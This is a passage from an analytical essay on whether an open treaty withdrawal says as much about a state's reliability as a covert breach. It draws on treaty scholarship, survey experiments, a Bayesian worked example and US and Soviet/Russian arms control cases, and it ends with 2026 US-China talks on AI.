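| Landmine-ban withdrawals, 2025 | Yes | Yes, by six months | Yes | Legality |
| Secretly prepared exit (imagined) | Yes, if the treaty leaves preparation free | The exit yes, the preparation no | No | Openness |

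A state can violate a treaty openly, as Russia probably did with New START, or deceive its partner without breaking any rule, as the imagined state does. No case in the table proves that a government has carried out such a deceptive but lawful exit. A successful one would look to outsiders like an ordinary withdrawal by a state whose engineers worked unusually fast.

Openness protects partners from surprise, so it matters most when a limit guards against a sudden military disadvantage. Legality preserves the rule for the remaining parties, which matters most when everyone can already see what is happening. A partner worried about surprise may therefore prefer an open breach that leaves the main limits in place to a lawful exit that the departing state has spent years preparing. The standard supreme-interests clause gives such a partner little protection, since it requires the departing state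 to explain why it is leaving but not to disclose how soon it could deploy the restricted weapon.

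## Whether an open exit says as much about reliability as a hidden breach

Critics who call an open exit as bad as a hidden breach may mean that it does as much harm, or that it is equally strong evidence of unreliability. A government choosing its next treaty partner needs to know how strong the evidence is, which can differ from how much harm was done. James Mattis, the American defense secretary, thought the 9M729 missile would bring Russia no significant military advantage, but building it in secret would still be strong evidence that Russia is unreliable. The American exit from the ABM Treaty removed every limit on missile defense at once, yet it may be much weaker evidence of how the United States would behave under another agreement.

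### What each act reveals

A state that withdraws under a treaty's exit clause shows that it will not stay in the treaty under all circumstances. Its partners also learn what kind of burden, or what change of government, was enough to make it leave. The withdrawal is little evidence that the state complies poorly while bound, and if it keeps to the treaty's limits through the notice period, that is some evidence that it complies well. Leaving openly is also evidence of candour, unless the state spent the treaty's last years preparing in secret.

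A covert violation is evidence against both a state's compliance and its candour. The violator should also get no credit for persistence, though this is less obvious because it remains a party, sometimes for years, and may praise the treaty in public. Partners value persistence because it keeps a limit in force after the limit has become burdensome, and the violator has stopped observing the limit.

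States need different things from their treaty partners. Under the nuclear deal, Iran filled the core of a reactor with concrete, which was hard to reverse, so it needed the other parties to stay in the deal. A state that could rearm quickly if warned depends more on its partners being open about leaving or breaking the treaty. Where verification is weak, compliance matters most, because nobody can check whether the other parties are complying.

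One act is also evidence of a state's reliability in only some of its agreements. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, give the example of a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and fails to build a website. A neighbour who has just met him might conclude that he is untrustworthy and not let him look after the house, but one who has known him for years would conclude only that he is bad at programming. They argue that, similarly, when a state breaks an agreement, other states have reason to doubt it only in agreements that it values no more than the broken one and whose costs rise and fall for similar reasons.

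Downs and Jones wrote about non-compliance, but their reasoning also applies to exit, since a state usually leaves a treaty when it thinks the treaty does it more harm than good. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is therefore evidence only about how the United States will treat agreements it values as little as it valued that one in 2001. The 9M729 missile is similarly limited as evidence of Russia's reliability, because Russia had been telling Washington since 2007 that it wanted to be free of the INF Treaty.

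### The case for equal weight

A state accepts an arms control limit because it needs the other side's restraint to last, often long enough to plan its own forces around it. Withdrawal ends that restraint as surely as a breach does. Withdrawal is lawful, but a self-judging clause only requires the departing state to name some extraordinary events and wait six months. If almost any state that wants to leave can meet those terms, partners learn hardly anything from seeing one do so. They should therefore judge a state as unreliable for leaving as they would for cheating.

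Helfer is mostly sympathetic to exit, but parts of his work support this argument. He thinks that abandoning a broad package of obligations can damage a state's reputation more than breaching a single commitment. He also argues that habitually leaving treaties or refusing to ratify them harms a state about as much as a record of violations. His example is the United States, which by 2005 had stayed out of or left many agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Other governments resented this partly because they thought the United States was benefiting from their cooperation without sharing the burdens.

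An exit can also exploit a state's partners as much as a breach would, if the state leaves after they have done their share but before it has done its own. Helfer cites the worry that a country could build civil nuclear plants with foreign help under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, give 90 days' notice and then use the plants to make weapons. He thinks such a state gains little in reputation by leaving instead of cheating. The ABM Treaty was harder to exploit this way because both sides were giving up the same kind of defence at the same time.

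Partners do not always care that an exit was lawful. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt notes that the chair of the Least Developed Countries group called the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement a "betrayal", although the United States had followed the agreement's rules.

One reply is that the partner accepted the exit clause when it signed, though it could have refused. *Treaty Denunciation and "Withdrawal" from Customary International Law* argues that states have no general right to leave treaties unilaterally, because such a right would make the detailed rules on withdrawal unnecessary. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that Koremenos and Nau found an exit clause in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties, but in fewer than half of the security agreements. The Soviet Union knowingly accepted an American promise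 that allowed withdrawal, and gained the same right for itself.

This reply shows that the partner has no grievance, but the withdrawal is still evidence about how reliable the state is. A landlord whose tenant uses a break clause has nothing to complain about, but may still expect the tenant to leave early again.

How much a withdrawal changes a state's reputation also depends on what its partners expected. Michael Tomz, who studied three centuries of sovereign debt, argues that investors revise their opinion of a country when it acts contrary to their expectations. If arms control works the same way, the American notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001 should have changed few opinions that day, because Bush had campaigned on leaving the treaty. Partners could have become less confident a year earlier that the United States would stay in its treaties.

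Another reply is that notice gives the partner time to respond. Negotiators seem to value this, since Koremenos and Nau found that treaties are more likely to have long notice periods when enforcement is a problem. Warning can be useful even without a limit on capability. An article in War on the Rocks on AI competition between the United States and China calls it a weaker bargain than a cap, but one that can reduce the harm from surprise. How much a notice period helps depends on how soon the departing state can deploy the weapon. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, its missile defence was still years from completion.

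The treaty's limits also stay in force until the notice period ends. As far as the public record shows, the United States kept the ABM Treaty's limits for all thirty years, so Moscow got American restraint in return for its own. If the American account of the 9M729 is right, the United States kept observing the INF Treaty for about a decade after Russia had stopped. Withdrawal ends restraint too, but unlike a hidden breach, it does so for both sides on a date they both know.

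The paperwork for a lawful withdrawal is easy, but a state that leaves a two-party treaty also releases its partner, so it cannot gain a banned weapon while its partner remains bound. This makes withdrawal unattractive to a state seeking a one-sided advantage, which is the kind partners have most reason to fear. A lawful exit is therefore evidence of a state's reliability, even though nobody checks the reasons given for it.

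This reply is weaker for treaties with many parties, where leaving can bring some of the same gains as cheating. As Schmidt points out, the remaining members stay bound after one state leaves, which can give the departing state an advantage over them. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty while Japan and South Korea remained in it.

None of these replies helps a partner that has relied on the treaty in ways it cannot undo. For that partner, reliability mostly means staying in the treaty, so the argument for giving an open exit the same weight as a hidden breach nearly succeeds.

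### The case for lesser weight

Some people consider an open exit weaker evidence of unreliability than a hidden breach, first because it keeps the partner informed. A state that gives notice tells its partner which limit will end and when, so the partner can decide how to respond. A hidden violator benefits from the partner's continued restraint, and would lose that benefit by disclosing the breach. A state that could have cheated but gave notice instead has passed up this advantage, which suggests some respect for the rules.

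Helfer found it puzzling that a government would leave a treaty in public when international law has such weak means of monitoring and punishing violators that it could probably cheat in private and get away with it. Part of his explanation is that the departing state is following the treaty's rules and may be signalling that it will "play by the rules" of later treaties. If so, its reputation for obeying the law may suffer little. It also escapes the penalties the treaty sets for violators and gives the other parties no legal ground to retaliate by breaking the treaty themselves. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* welcomed this account and compared earlier scholarship to a law of contract that covered formation, performance and breach, but not how a party might lawfully end a contract early.

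Helfer's other explanation is that open withdrawal gives a government leverage. A government that wants a treaty rewritten has to threaten publicly to leave, and the notice period gives the other parties time to offer better terms. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined both.

The leverage explanation shows that openness is not always a sign of honesty, because under some treaties secret cheating would be pointless. If every country's air traffic controllers have agreed to speak English, a country that quietly switches to another language harms mainly itself. In arms control, however, each side may do best by cheating while the other complies, so giving notice is better evidence of honesty, provided the state could have cheated without being caught.

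In 2001 the United States probably could not have violated the ABM Treaty secretly, because a national missile defence is hard to hide. Its decision to give notice is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Rumsfeld's postponement of tests that autumn is stronger evidence, because the United States could have run them openly and left Russia to complain. A cruise missile is easier to hide than a missile defence, so Russia faced a temptation to cheat secretly under the INF Treaty that the United States barely faced under the ABM Treaty.

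Another objection is that openness is less risky for a strong state. Helfer expects powerful states to gain much more than weaker ones from threatening to leave. When the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001, it was far richer than Russia and had little to fear from Russia's response. If Russia had left the INF Treaty in 2008, it would have freed a richer rival to put missiles back in Europe. Some of the apparent American candour may reflect American strength, and partners cannot tell from the ABM case how the United States would act if it were weaker.

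But a state in a weak position can still act openly. Russia announced its suspension of New START in 2023 and the end of its missile moratorium in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, each far smaller than Russia, gave six months' notice before leaving the landmine ban. The objection justifies giving a strong state less credit for leaving openly, but it does not excuse a weaker state for hiding a violation.

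An exit can also destroy more than a breach does. Leaving a two-party treaty ends the limit and any inspections, data exchanges and joint commission. If a violator stays in, the honest party keeps a forum and a legal basis for demanding a return to compliance. American complaints made on that basis over several years helped get the illegal Soviet radar dismantled. A 2014 article on the Carnegie Endowment's website argued that leaving the INF Treaty would damage American and allied security without punishing Russia. It urged the United States to protect the treaty and answer Russia's violation with a proportionate response that would deny it any benefit.

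This is a strong reason to fear exits, but it concerns how much partners lose, not how honest the departing state is. The end of inspections does affect later judgements of reliability, because partners lose a way to find out whether the state's conduct is good or bad.

### What partners can observe

A state cannot withdraw from a treaty without telling its partners, but they learn of a covert violation only if someone detects it. Schmidt notes that the League of Nations created a global register of treaties and that the United Nations continued it, so all states know of withdrawals.

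Scholars can study only the violations that somebody has discovered or suspected, so what they know about violators comes from those who were careless or unlucky. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021), for example, applies the same twelve questions to four sets of violations: Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet radar, Iraq's under UN resolutions and North Korea's nuclear programme. Other governments knew of all four or at least suspected them. Governments can also suspect breaches that never happened, and the institute describes some of Iraq's violations as only "apparent".

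Governments have signed treaties knowing that they might miss some cheating. The Carter administration conceded this in a report on SALT II, a proposed treaty on strategic weapons. According to the Heritage Foundation, the report said that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance. That may be enough for military planners, but it helps little in judging a partner's honesty, because a state can be just as deceitful about a small violation as about a large one.

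A partner that only compares known offences will therefore judge states that leave too harshly and states that cheat too leniently. It will also misread clean records if it ignores how likely it was to have found a breach. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, so an absence of known violations was weaker evidence of compliance after that year. A clean record is stronger evidence when a government's budgets are public and its legislature and press ask questions, because a secret programme would be harder to hide.

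Even a violation that partners discover may be evidence about them as well as about the violator. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion and the injured country's political and military responses, including military measures that went beyond restoring the earlier balance. If partners usually do little about violations, even a fairly honest state may be tempted to cheat. Its breach is then weaker evidence of bad character than a breach by a state that expected a severe response.

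### An example with three types of state

An example with invented numbers shows how much a partner might learn from each act. Suppose there are three types of state. A stayer keeps its treaties and gives one up only under extreme pressure. A leaver keeps a treaty's limits while it is a party but withdraws when the treaty no longer suits it. A cheat would rather remain a party and break the limits in secret. Suppose we follow 100 states of each type for ten years, each in a treaty with a complying partner. Assume no state both leaves and cheats, and partners detect half of all secret breaches.

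| | Stayers | Leavers | Cheats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Leave openly | 5 | 50 | 15 | 70 |
| Breach in secret | 2 | 6 | 80 | 88 |
| Breach and are detected | 1 | 3 | 40 | 44 |
| Neither leave nor are detected in a breach | 94 | 47 | 45 | 186 |

The partner does not know which type of state it faces, and starts by giving each type a one in three chance. If the state leaves openly, it is one of the 70 that do. Five of those are stayers, 50 are leavers and 15 are cheats, so the chances are now about 7, 71 and 21 per cent respectively. If the partner detects a breach, the state is one of 44, and the chances are about 2, 7 and 91 per cent. These revisions follow Bayes' rule, in which the partner multiplies the starting chance of each type by the chance that this type would do what the partner has seen, then divides by the sum of these products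 for all types.

The argument for giving exits and breaches equal weight is partly right, because a partner that needs a stayer has almost as much reason to worry about an exit as about a breach. The chance that the state is a stayer falls from 33 per cent to 7 per cent after an exit and to 2 per cent after a detected breach.

The two acts differ much more as evidence of cheating. In the example, a detected breach raises the chance that the state is a cheat from 33 per cent to 91, while an open exit lowers it to 21, because cheats leave less often than the other two types do on average. A partner that mainly fears deception should therefore find an open exit slightly reassuring.

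In the example, partners see 70 exits but only 44 of the 88 breaches. Nearly a quarter of the states with clean records, 44 of 186, have broken the limit without being caught. A state with a clean record has a 24 per cent chance of being a cheat, slightly higher than the chance for a state that left openly. It is still much the better partner overall, because it has a 51 per cent chance of being a stayer.

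### Which assumptions drive the result

The conclusion about exits depends most on how often cheats leave openly. If 50 in 100 cheats did so, the same rate as leavers, a state that left would be equally likely to be either, at about 48 per cent each. An exit lowers the probability that a state is a cheat if fewer than 28 in 100 cheats leave openly, and raises it otherwise.

Helfer describes a 1984 experiment in which John Orbell and colleagues gave players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the others cooperate, the option of leaving with a fixed payment. They expected cooperators to leave more readily because cooperators earned less than defectors, but more defectors left. The researchers thought that concern for the group had kept the cooperators in. The result fits the assumption that cheats leave more often than stayers, at 15 in 100 compared with 5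 in 100. But the experiment had no separate group like the leavers, and the players were not governments with a secret weapon to protect. It gives some reason to raise the figure of 15, but does not show by how much.

Exits from real treaties are far rarer than in the example (Schmidt counts 572 unilateral exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, against more than 74,000 ratifications). But if all three types left a tenth as often, the chances that an exiting state is of each type would be the same, because they depend only on how often each type leaves compared with the others.

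If partners detect breaches by every type of state at the same rate, that rate doesn't affect how strongly a detected breach suggests that the state is a cheat. Cheats may be better at hiding their breaches, but they would have to be much better to change the conclusion. If partners caught half the breaches by stayers and leavers, they would have to catch fewer than one in twenty of those by cheats before a detected breach was more likely to have come from a stayer or leaver than from a cheat.

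The detection rate matters much more for clean records. If partners detected only a tenth of breaches, a state with a clean record would have a 35 per cent chance of being a cheat. If they detected nine-tenths, the chance would be 9 per cent. Good verification therefore helps honest states as well as their partners, because it makes a clean record more convincing.

A detected breach is such strong evidence partly because leavers rarely cheat when they can withdraw instead. Helfer describes an exit clause as a safety valve for states that would otherwise become habitual violators. Suppose the treaty had no such clause and 30 in 100 leavers, rather than six, broke it in secret. The state behind a detected breach would then be a cheat 71 per cent of the time and a leaver 27 per cent. Breaking a treaty is therefore stronger evidence of unreliability when the state could have left lawfully, as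 Russia could have left the INF Treaty on six months' notice.

The figures for breaches also assume that the accusation is true. Suppose partners wrongly accused five more states in every 100 of each type. The chance that an accused state was a cheat would fall from 91 per cent to 76. Russia denies that the 9M729 broke the treaty, and the public evidence does not prove that it did, so the lower figure fits that case better. It is still well above the 21 per cent for a state that left openly.

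The exit figures apply only to unprovoked exits, like the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. If the partner were cheating, 60 of the stayers, 90 of the leavers and 60 of the cheats might leave. The chance that a departing state was a stayer would then be 29 per cent, only slightly below the initial 33 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting chances. A partner that began by thinking 60 per cent of states were stayers, 30 per cent leavers and 10 per cent cheats would put the chance that a state is a cheat at 8 per cent after an exit and 73 per cent after a detected breach. It would be less suspicious in both cases, but the two chances would still be far apart.

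Finally, the example gives each state a single type, which Downs and Jones would dispute. A state may be a leaver on missile defence and a stayer on nuclear testing. Its type may also change with its government. Clinton tried to amend the ABM Treaty and Bush gave notice of withdrawal within a year of taking office, so an exit under one American president is weaker evidence about the next. By contrast, Vladimir Putin was already leading Russia when, according to the United States, work on the 9M729 began, and he has led it since, as president or prime minister.

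## How partners react to each kind of conduct, and whether it repeats

After a state leaves a treaty, the other members cooperate with it less, while outsiders cooperate with it about as much as before. Governments therefore do not seem to reason like the partner in the three-type example, who would become warier of any state that left a treaty, even a treaty the partner had never joined.

### Fellow members and outsiders after an exit

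The best evidence comes from Schmidt, who collected United Nations records of ratifications and withdrawals for 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. He looked for unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while others remain bound, excluding cases such as the joint dissolution of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. He kept only the first exit from each treaty, which left 222, because one departure makes others more likely and partners might already expect the later ones.

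He measured cooperation by counting the treaties a state ratified each year that the leaving state had already joined. He matched each fellow member of the abandoned treaty with up to five non-members that had similar power, political systems and trade, and had cooperated with the leaving state to a similar degree in the four years before the exit. He then subtracted the change among non-members from the change among members, to remove the effect of anything common to both groups, such as a general lull in treaty-making. In his example, members ratify an average of 1.5 such treaties before the exit and 0.5 after it, while non-members go from 1 to 0.5. Subtracting the non-members' fall of 0.5 from the members' fall of 1 leaves a fall of 0.5 as the effect of the exit.

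After a state left a treaty, its fellow members' ratifications fell by 7.9 per cent relative to those of non-members over seven years. The gap was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and 9.8 per cent after four. An average treaty had about 25 members, which would otherwise have made about 368 ratifications over the seven years, so the fall amounts to about 29. Non-members' ratifications showed no statistically significant change. Schmidt repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened up to five years earlier and found no consistent decline, so worsening relations before the exit probably do not explain the result.

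These findings count against the idea that leaving a treaty gives a state a general reputation for unreliability. If it did, outsiders should have pulled back too, since they can learn of withdrawals as easily as members can. Schmidt argues that states learn mainly from direct experience. Fellow members see a state break its promise to them, and they are harmed by the withdrawal. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, Iran's president said that mutual trust was gone. Australia was not a party to the deal, and its prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, expressed regret but noted that Trump had long promised to leave.

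Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced members' cooperation on human rights and the environment, while exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a weaker effect on cooperation in other areas. Members reacted more strongly when a major power left, when the treaty had many members, and when it was the charter of an international organisation.

But the case against a general reputation is weaker than it first appears, because a state that ratifies a treaty with dozens of members risks little on any one of them. Outsiders could therefore doubt the leaving state and still join such treaties alongside it, yet hesitate over a two-party treaty in which it would be their only partner. Schmidt's graphs also show a slight dip in non-members' ratifications after major powers leave, though he does not test that dip separately.

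Schmidt's case study is France, which in March 1966 announced its withdrawal from the NATO agreement on allied forces stationed in one another's countries. Charles de Gaulle had talked of leaving NATO since 1958, and the allies had been preparing since 1965. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to stay polite. Even so, when de Gaulle told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American troops must leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. American and West German officials then sought tougher terms for keeping French troops in Germany. Schmidt found no comment from Japanese officials in two months of The Japan Times. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France, but this is weak evidence that Soviet leaders thought France reliable, since they had an obvious interest in dividing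 NATO.

Schmidt's results describe lawful withdrawal almost exclusively. The timing of the notice broke the treaty's terms in only two of the 222 cases. In one of them, Britain left a European agreement on visas for refugees in 2003 with four days' notice instead of three months. The records do not include states that stop complying without filing a notice or states that cheat in secret.

The sample is also a poor match for arms control between two powers. Only nine of the exits were from security treaties. Schmidt excluded two-party treaties because the records seldom show which side ended them, so the ABM exit is missing. He found no statistically significant effect for treaties with fewer than 19 members. The study therefore gives no good reason to expect a 7.9 per cent fall after an exit from a treaty with two or five parties.

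Schmidt mainly measured how partners react, not whether their reactions are justified. His only finding about the later conduct of states that withdrew is that they joined fewer treaties than before, with both fellow members and outsiders. This suggests a broader retreat from international commitments, but it does not show whether they complied with the treaties they were still in.

### Experiments on broken promises and denials

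Treaty records cannot show how partners react to hidden breaches, so researchers use survey experiments, in which people are randomly assigned to read different versions of an imagined event. In October 2016, 1,098 Americans read that South Korea had promised the United States in a security treaty not to mistreat prisoners of war. In one version, an independent monitor found that South Korea had kept the promise. In the other, the monitor found that it had violated the promise in its treatment of captured North Korean special forces. Americans who read about the violation were 23.3 percentage points less confident that South Korea would keep a new treaty protecting historical artefacts in wartime. A month later, 1,000 South Koreans read a matching story and estimated how confident Americans would be. The violation lowered their estimates by 12.6 points.

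The Americans were less distrustful when the new treaty's subject was further from that of the broken one. Among those who had read of the violation, confidence was 4.7 points higher for the artefacts treaty than for a new treaty on prisoners, and another 10 points higher for a treaty on tariffs. This fits Downs and Jones's view that breaking a promise mainly reduces trust in similar promises. Some respondents may have thought tariff promises easier to keep, though the Americans more often wrote in their explanations that the subjects were unrelated.

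South Koreans expected the loss of trust to spread further across issues than it did. They thought Americans would trust them slightly more on artefacts than on prisoners, but no more on tariffs than on artefacts. If citizens elsewhere make the same mistake, fear for their country's reputation may restrain a government more than the actual loss of trust would justify.

Partners also judge rivals more harshly than allies. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up by either China or Japan in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up could be a departure from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This lowered belief in the country's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale for China, but by only 0.16 for Japan. It did not significantly change respondents' willingness to work with either government. A NATO member's judgment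 of the American and Russian records may therefore reflect its own alliances as well as the two countries' conduct.

A state that secretly breaches a treaty usually denies it. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) tested whether denial works. About 2,800 Americans read about one unnamed country accused of invading a neighbour and another accused of imprisoning its opponents. Each government either declined to comment, denied the facts, attacked the law as outdated, or admitted the act and pleaded special circumstances. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body. All respondents rated their support for four responses, including economic sanctions and aid to the victims.

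Denial made respondents less certain that the government was guilty, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. It lowered their support for punishment by 0.16, a fifth of a standard deviation. The country's past record of obeying or breaking international law, which the researchers also varied at random, affected support slightly more. Pleading special circumstances lowered support for punishment by 0.28, while attacking the law had no clear effect. The United Nations rebuttal cancelled the effect of denial but only partly offset the plea of special circumstances. The pattern was similar among 285 officials, mostly American, whom Morse and Pratt recruited from foreign and defence ministries, though the effect of denial was less certain in that small group.

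These results bear on the INF dispute in two ways. No neutral body could rebut Russia's denials over the 9M729, because inspections had lapsed and the treaty's joint commission consisted of the parties themselves. Denial should work best in those conditions, at least on people who have not seen the intelligence. The success of pleading special circumstances also suggests that a government can sometimes do better by admitting what it did and explaining why. A state that gives notice of withdrawal makes a similar appeal, but it is defending an act that the treaty allows, so the experiment is only loosely relevant to withdrawal.

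No published experiment appears to compare exit with breach directly. A good one would describe the same treaty and the same new weapon to all respondents, vary only whether the state gave notice or built the weapon in secret, and ask whether they would trust that state in another treaty. Comparing the 23.3-point fall in the prisoners experiment with Schmidt's 7.9 per cent cannot replace such a test or show that breaches are three times as damaging, because the first figure measures what citizens believed moments after reading a story and the second measures what governments did over seven years.

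The closest experiment on exit concerns the Paris climate agreement. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate surveyed Americans before and after President Donald Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave it, and they also ran a survey in Argentina. According to Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026), news of the American exit slightly lowered Argentines' concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on their support for the agreement or for international law. However, the survey measured support for institutions, and Argentines could have kept supporting the agreement while trusting the United States less.

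### American exits since 2002

The United States has left many agreements and international bodies since the ABM Treaty. The main cases before 2026 are these:

| Agreement or body | How the United States left | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol letting the International Court of Justice hear consular disputes | Notice in March 2005 | Did not return |
| Iran nuclear deal | Announcement in May 2018 | Did not return |
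| UN Human Rights Council | Announcement in June 2018 | Returned under President Joe Biden, left again in 2025 |
| Friendship treaty of 1955 with Iran | Announcement in October 2018 | Did not return |
| UNESCO | Exit took effect at the end of 2018 | Rejoined in 2023, gave notice again in 2025 |
| INF Treaty | Exit took effect in August 2019 | Treaty ended |
| Open Skies Treaty | Exit took effect in November 2020 | Did not return |
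| Paris climate agreement | Exit took effect in November 2020 | Rejoined in 2021, left again in January 2026 |
| World Health Organization | Notice in July 2020 | Biden cancelled the notice in 2021, Trump left in January 2026 |

In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from dozens of other organisations and agreements, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris agreement is based.

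American exits clearly repeat, but they cluster under particular presidents. Of those in the table, George W. Bush made the one in 2005 and Trump made the rest. Biden reversed several. A partner in 2021 could reasonably have hoped that the pattern was specific to Trump, but by January 2026 the United States had left the Paris agreement twice, and that hope looked less justified.

Few of these cases concern arms control. Besides the ABM and INF treaties, the closest is the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States attributed its withdrawal to Russian restrictions on those flights. If the complaint was fair, this exit was at least partly provoked, like the one from the INF Treaty. The list also leaves out the treaties that the United States kept. The country stayed in New START until it expired in 2026, and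 it remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States announced every exit in the table, but it has hidden other conduct. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration held terrorist suspects at secret sites and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", as Morse and Pratt recount. The administration denied that waterboarding was torture. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland had violated the European Convention on Human Rights through its part in the programme. The episode shows that American officials will conceal a practice when they expect others to call it illegal. It is weaker evidence about arms control, where the temptation to cheat and the means of checking are different.

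### Soviet and Russian concealed breaches

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the largest known concealed breach of an arms control treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, but it expanded its programme in the 1970s, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

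In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. The United States has since accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

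The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could hide its weapons programme for well over a decade. It could also have left lawfully on three months' notice, under a clause much like those in the ABM and INF treaties. The programme meets every part of the definition of a covert violation, and Yeltsin's admission makes it much better evidence than the later, disputed accusations against Russia.

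The illegal radar that the United States detected near Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, in 1983 fits the definition less neatly. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide defence. The Soviet Union could not hide so large a structure, so it lied about its purpose. It let American congressmen visit the unfinished site in September 1987, but kept to its false explanation until the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989.

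Two later accusations against Russia resemble these cases, and Russia denies both. The first concerns the 9M729 missile. In the second, the British government says Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Less than six months earlier, Russia had announced that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons, as the Chemical Weapons Convention required.

A state that has concealed treaty violations can still give notice and withdraw openly when that suits it better, as Russia has done. It left the Open Skies Treaty in 2021, after the United States had left, and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2023, after suspending its participation in 2007.

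### How much a short list can show

Two admitted Soviet breaches and two disputed Russian ones are a small sample. Suppose two states each joined ten similar treaties, and partners discovered three concealed breaches, each of a different treaty. Even if both states were equally likely to cheat, the same state would have committed all three breaches about one time in five. If a state had cheated on three of its ten treaties, its underlying rate of cheating could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

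The American list is longer, but it contains fewer separate decisions than it seems to, because an order to leave dozens of organisations on one day is closer to one choice than to dozens. Leaving a cultural body such as UNESCO is also doubtful evidence of how a state will treat a weapons treaty. People who compile lists of exits or breaches usually start from those events and seldom count the treaties the state kept.

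The details of a single case can reveal more than a count of cases. The Soviet biological weapons programme required laboratories, factories, a false civilian organisation and thousands of staff, so it cannot have been one official's lapse. It shows that the Soviet state was able and willing to organise deception on that scale under a treaty it had helped to write. It is less direct evidence about today's Russia, because the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 and Yeltsin's government disclosed what earlier governments had hidden.

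### Whether a record belongs to a leader or a state

Partners mostly seem to hold the state, rather than its leader, responsible for an exit. Schmidt compared states whose leader changed in the six years after leaving a treaty with states whose leader did not. Fellow members reduced their cooperation with both groups by about the same amount. He first checked that leaving a treaty did not make a change of leader more likely, which would have distorted the comparison. France was an exception. Many of its allies had believed they could wait for de Gaulle to go, and their ratifications recovered by 1972, after his death in 1970. Schmidt thinks leaders with that much personal influence are rare.

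Other research puts more weight on individual leaders. McManus, in *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, reports that existing studies find that leaders acquire international reputations from their own past behaviour, and adds that their choices at home matter too. That work concerns how leaders will act in a crisis, and partners may base that judgment more on the individual leader than they would a judgment about whether a country will keep a treaty. Bang-Jensen takes a position in between, attributing exits partly to leaders' beliefs about what makes international law legitimate, and those beliefs to political trust within the state. If so, a new leader from the same political culture might leave treaties for much the same reasons.

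Studies of alliances by Douglas Gibler and by Mark Crescenzi and colleagues also point to lasting harm, linking broken commitments to difficulty in forming new alliances. Crescenzi's group argues that a state judges a possible ally by how that ally treated countries with foreign policies similar to the judging state's. This seems to conflict with Schmidt's finding that outsiders do not react, but both could be right if the only outsiders that react are those that see themselves in the abandoned partner's position. Schmidt matched states on power, political system and trade but not on foreign policy, so a reaction confined to a few similar states could disappear in his average.

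American exits may be better judged by the party in power than by the country as a whole. They stopped when the presidency changed hands in 2021 and resumed when Trump returned. Each exit may also build support for further ones. Good Authority reports that Republican support for the Paris agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower just after Trump's withdrawal announcement in January 2025 than before it. If that drop lasted, which the survey cannot show, a future Republican president would face less resistance from supporters to leaving again. Partners who hold the whole country responsible are harsh on presidents who keep treaties, but they are right that those presidents cannot bind their successors.

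Concealed programmes depend less on who is in office than withdrawals do. A president has to decide to leave a treaty, whereas a secret programme continues until somebody stops it, and stopping it openly means admitting the earlier lies. The Soviet biological programme continued under Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov, Konstantin Chernenko and Mikhail Gorbachev. A new leader can still admit the violation, as Yeltsin did in 1992. But partners cannot assume that a new government has ended a hidden breach because its foreign policy has become friendlier. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty and accepted its inspections while the biological programme was still running.

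## What the two records predict under an AI agreement with an exit clause

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of dangerous incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on the systems it may develop. In September President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which incidents to pass on.

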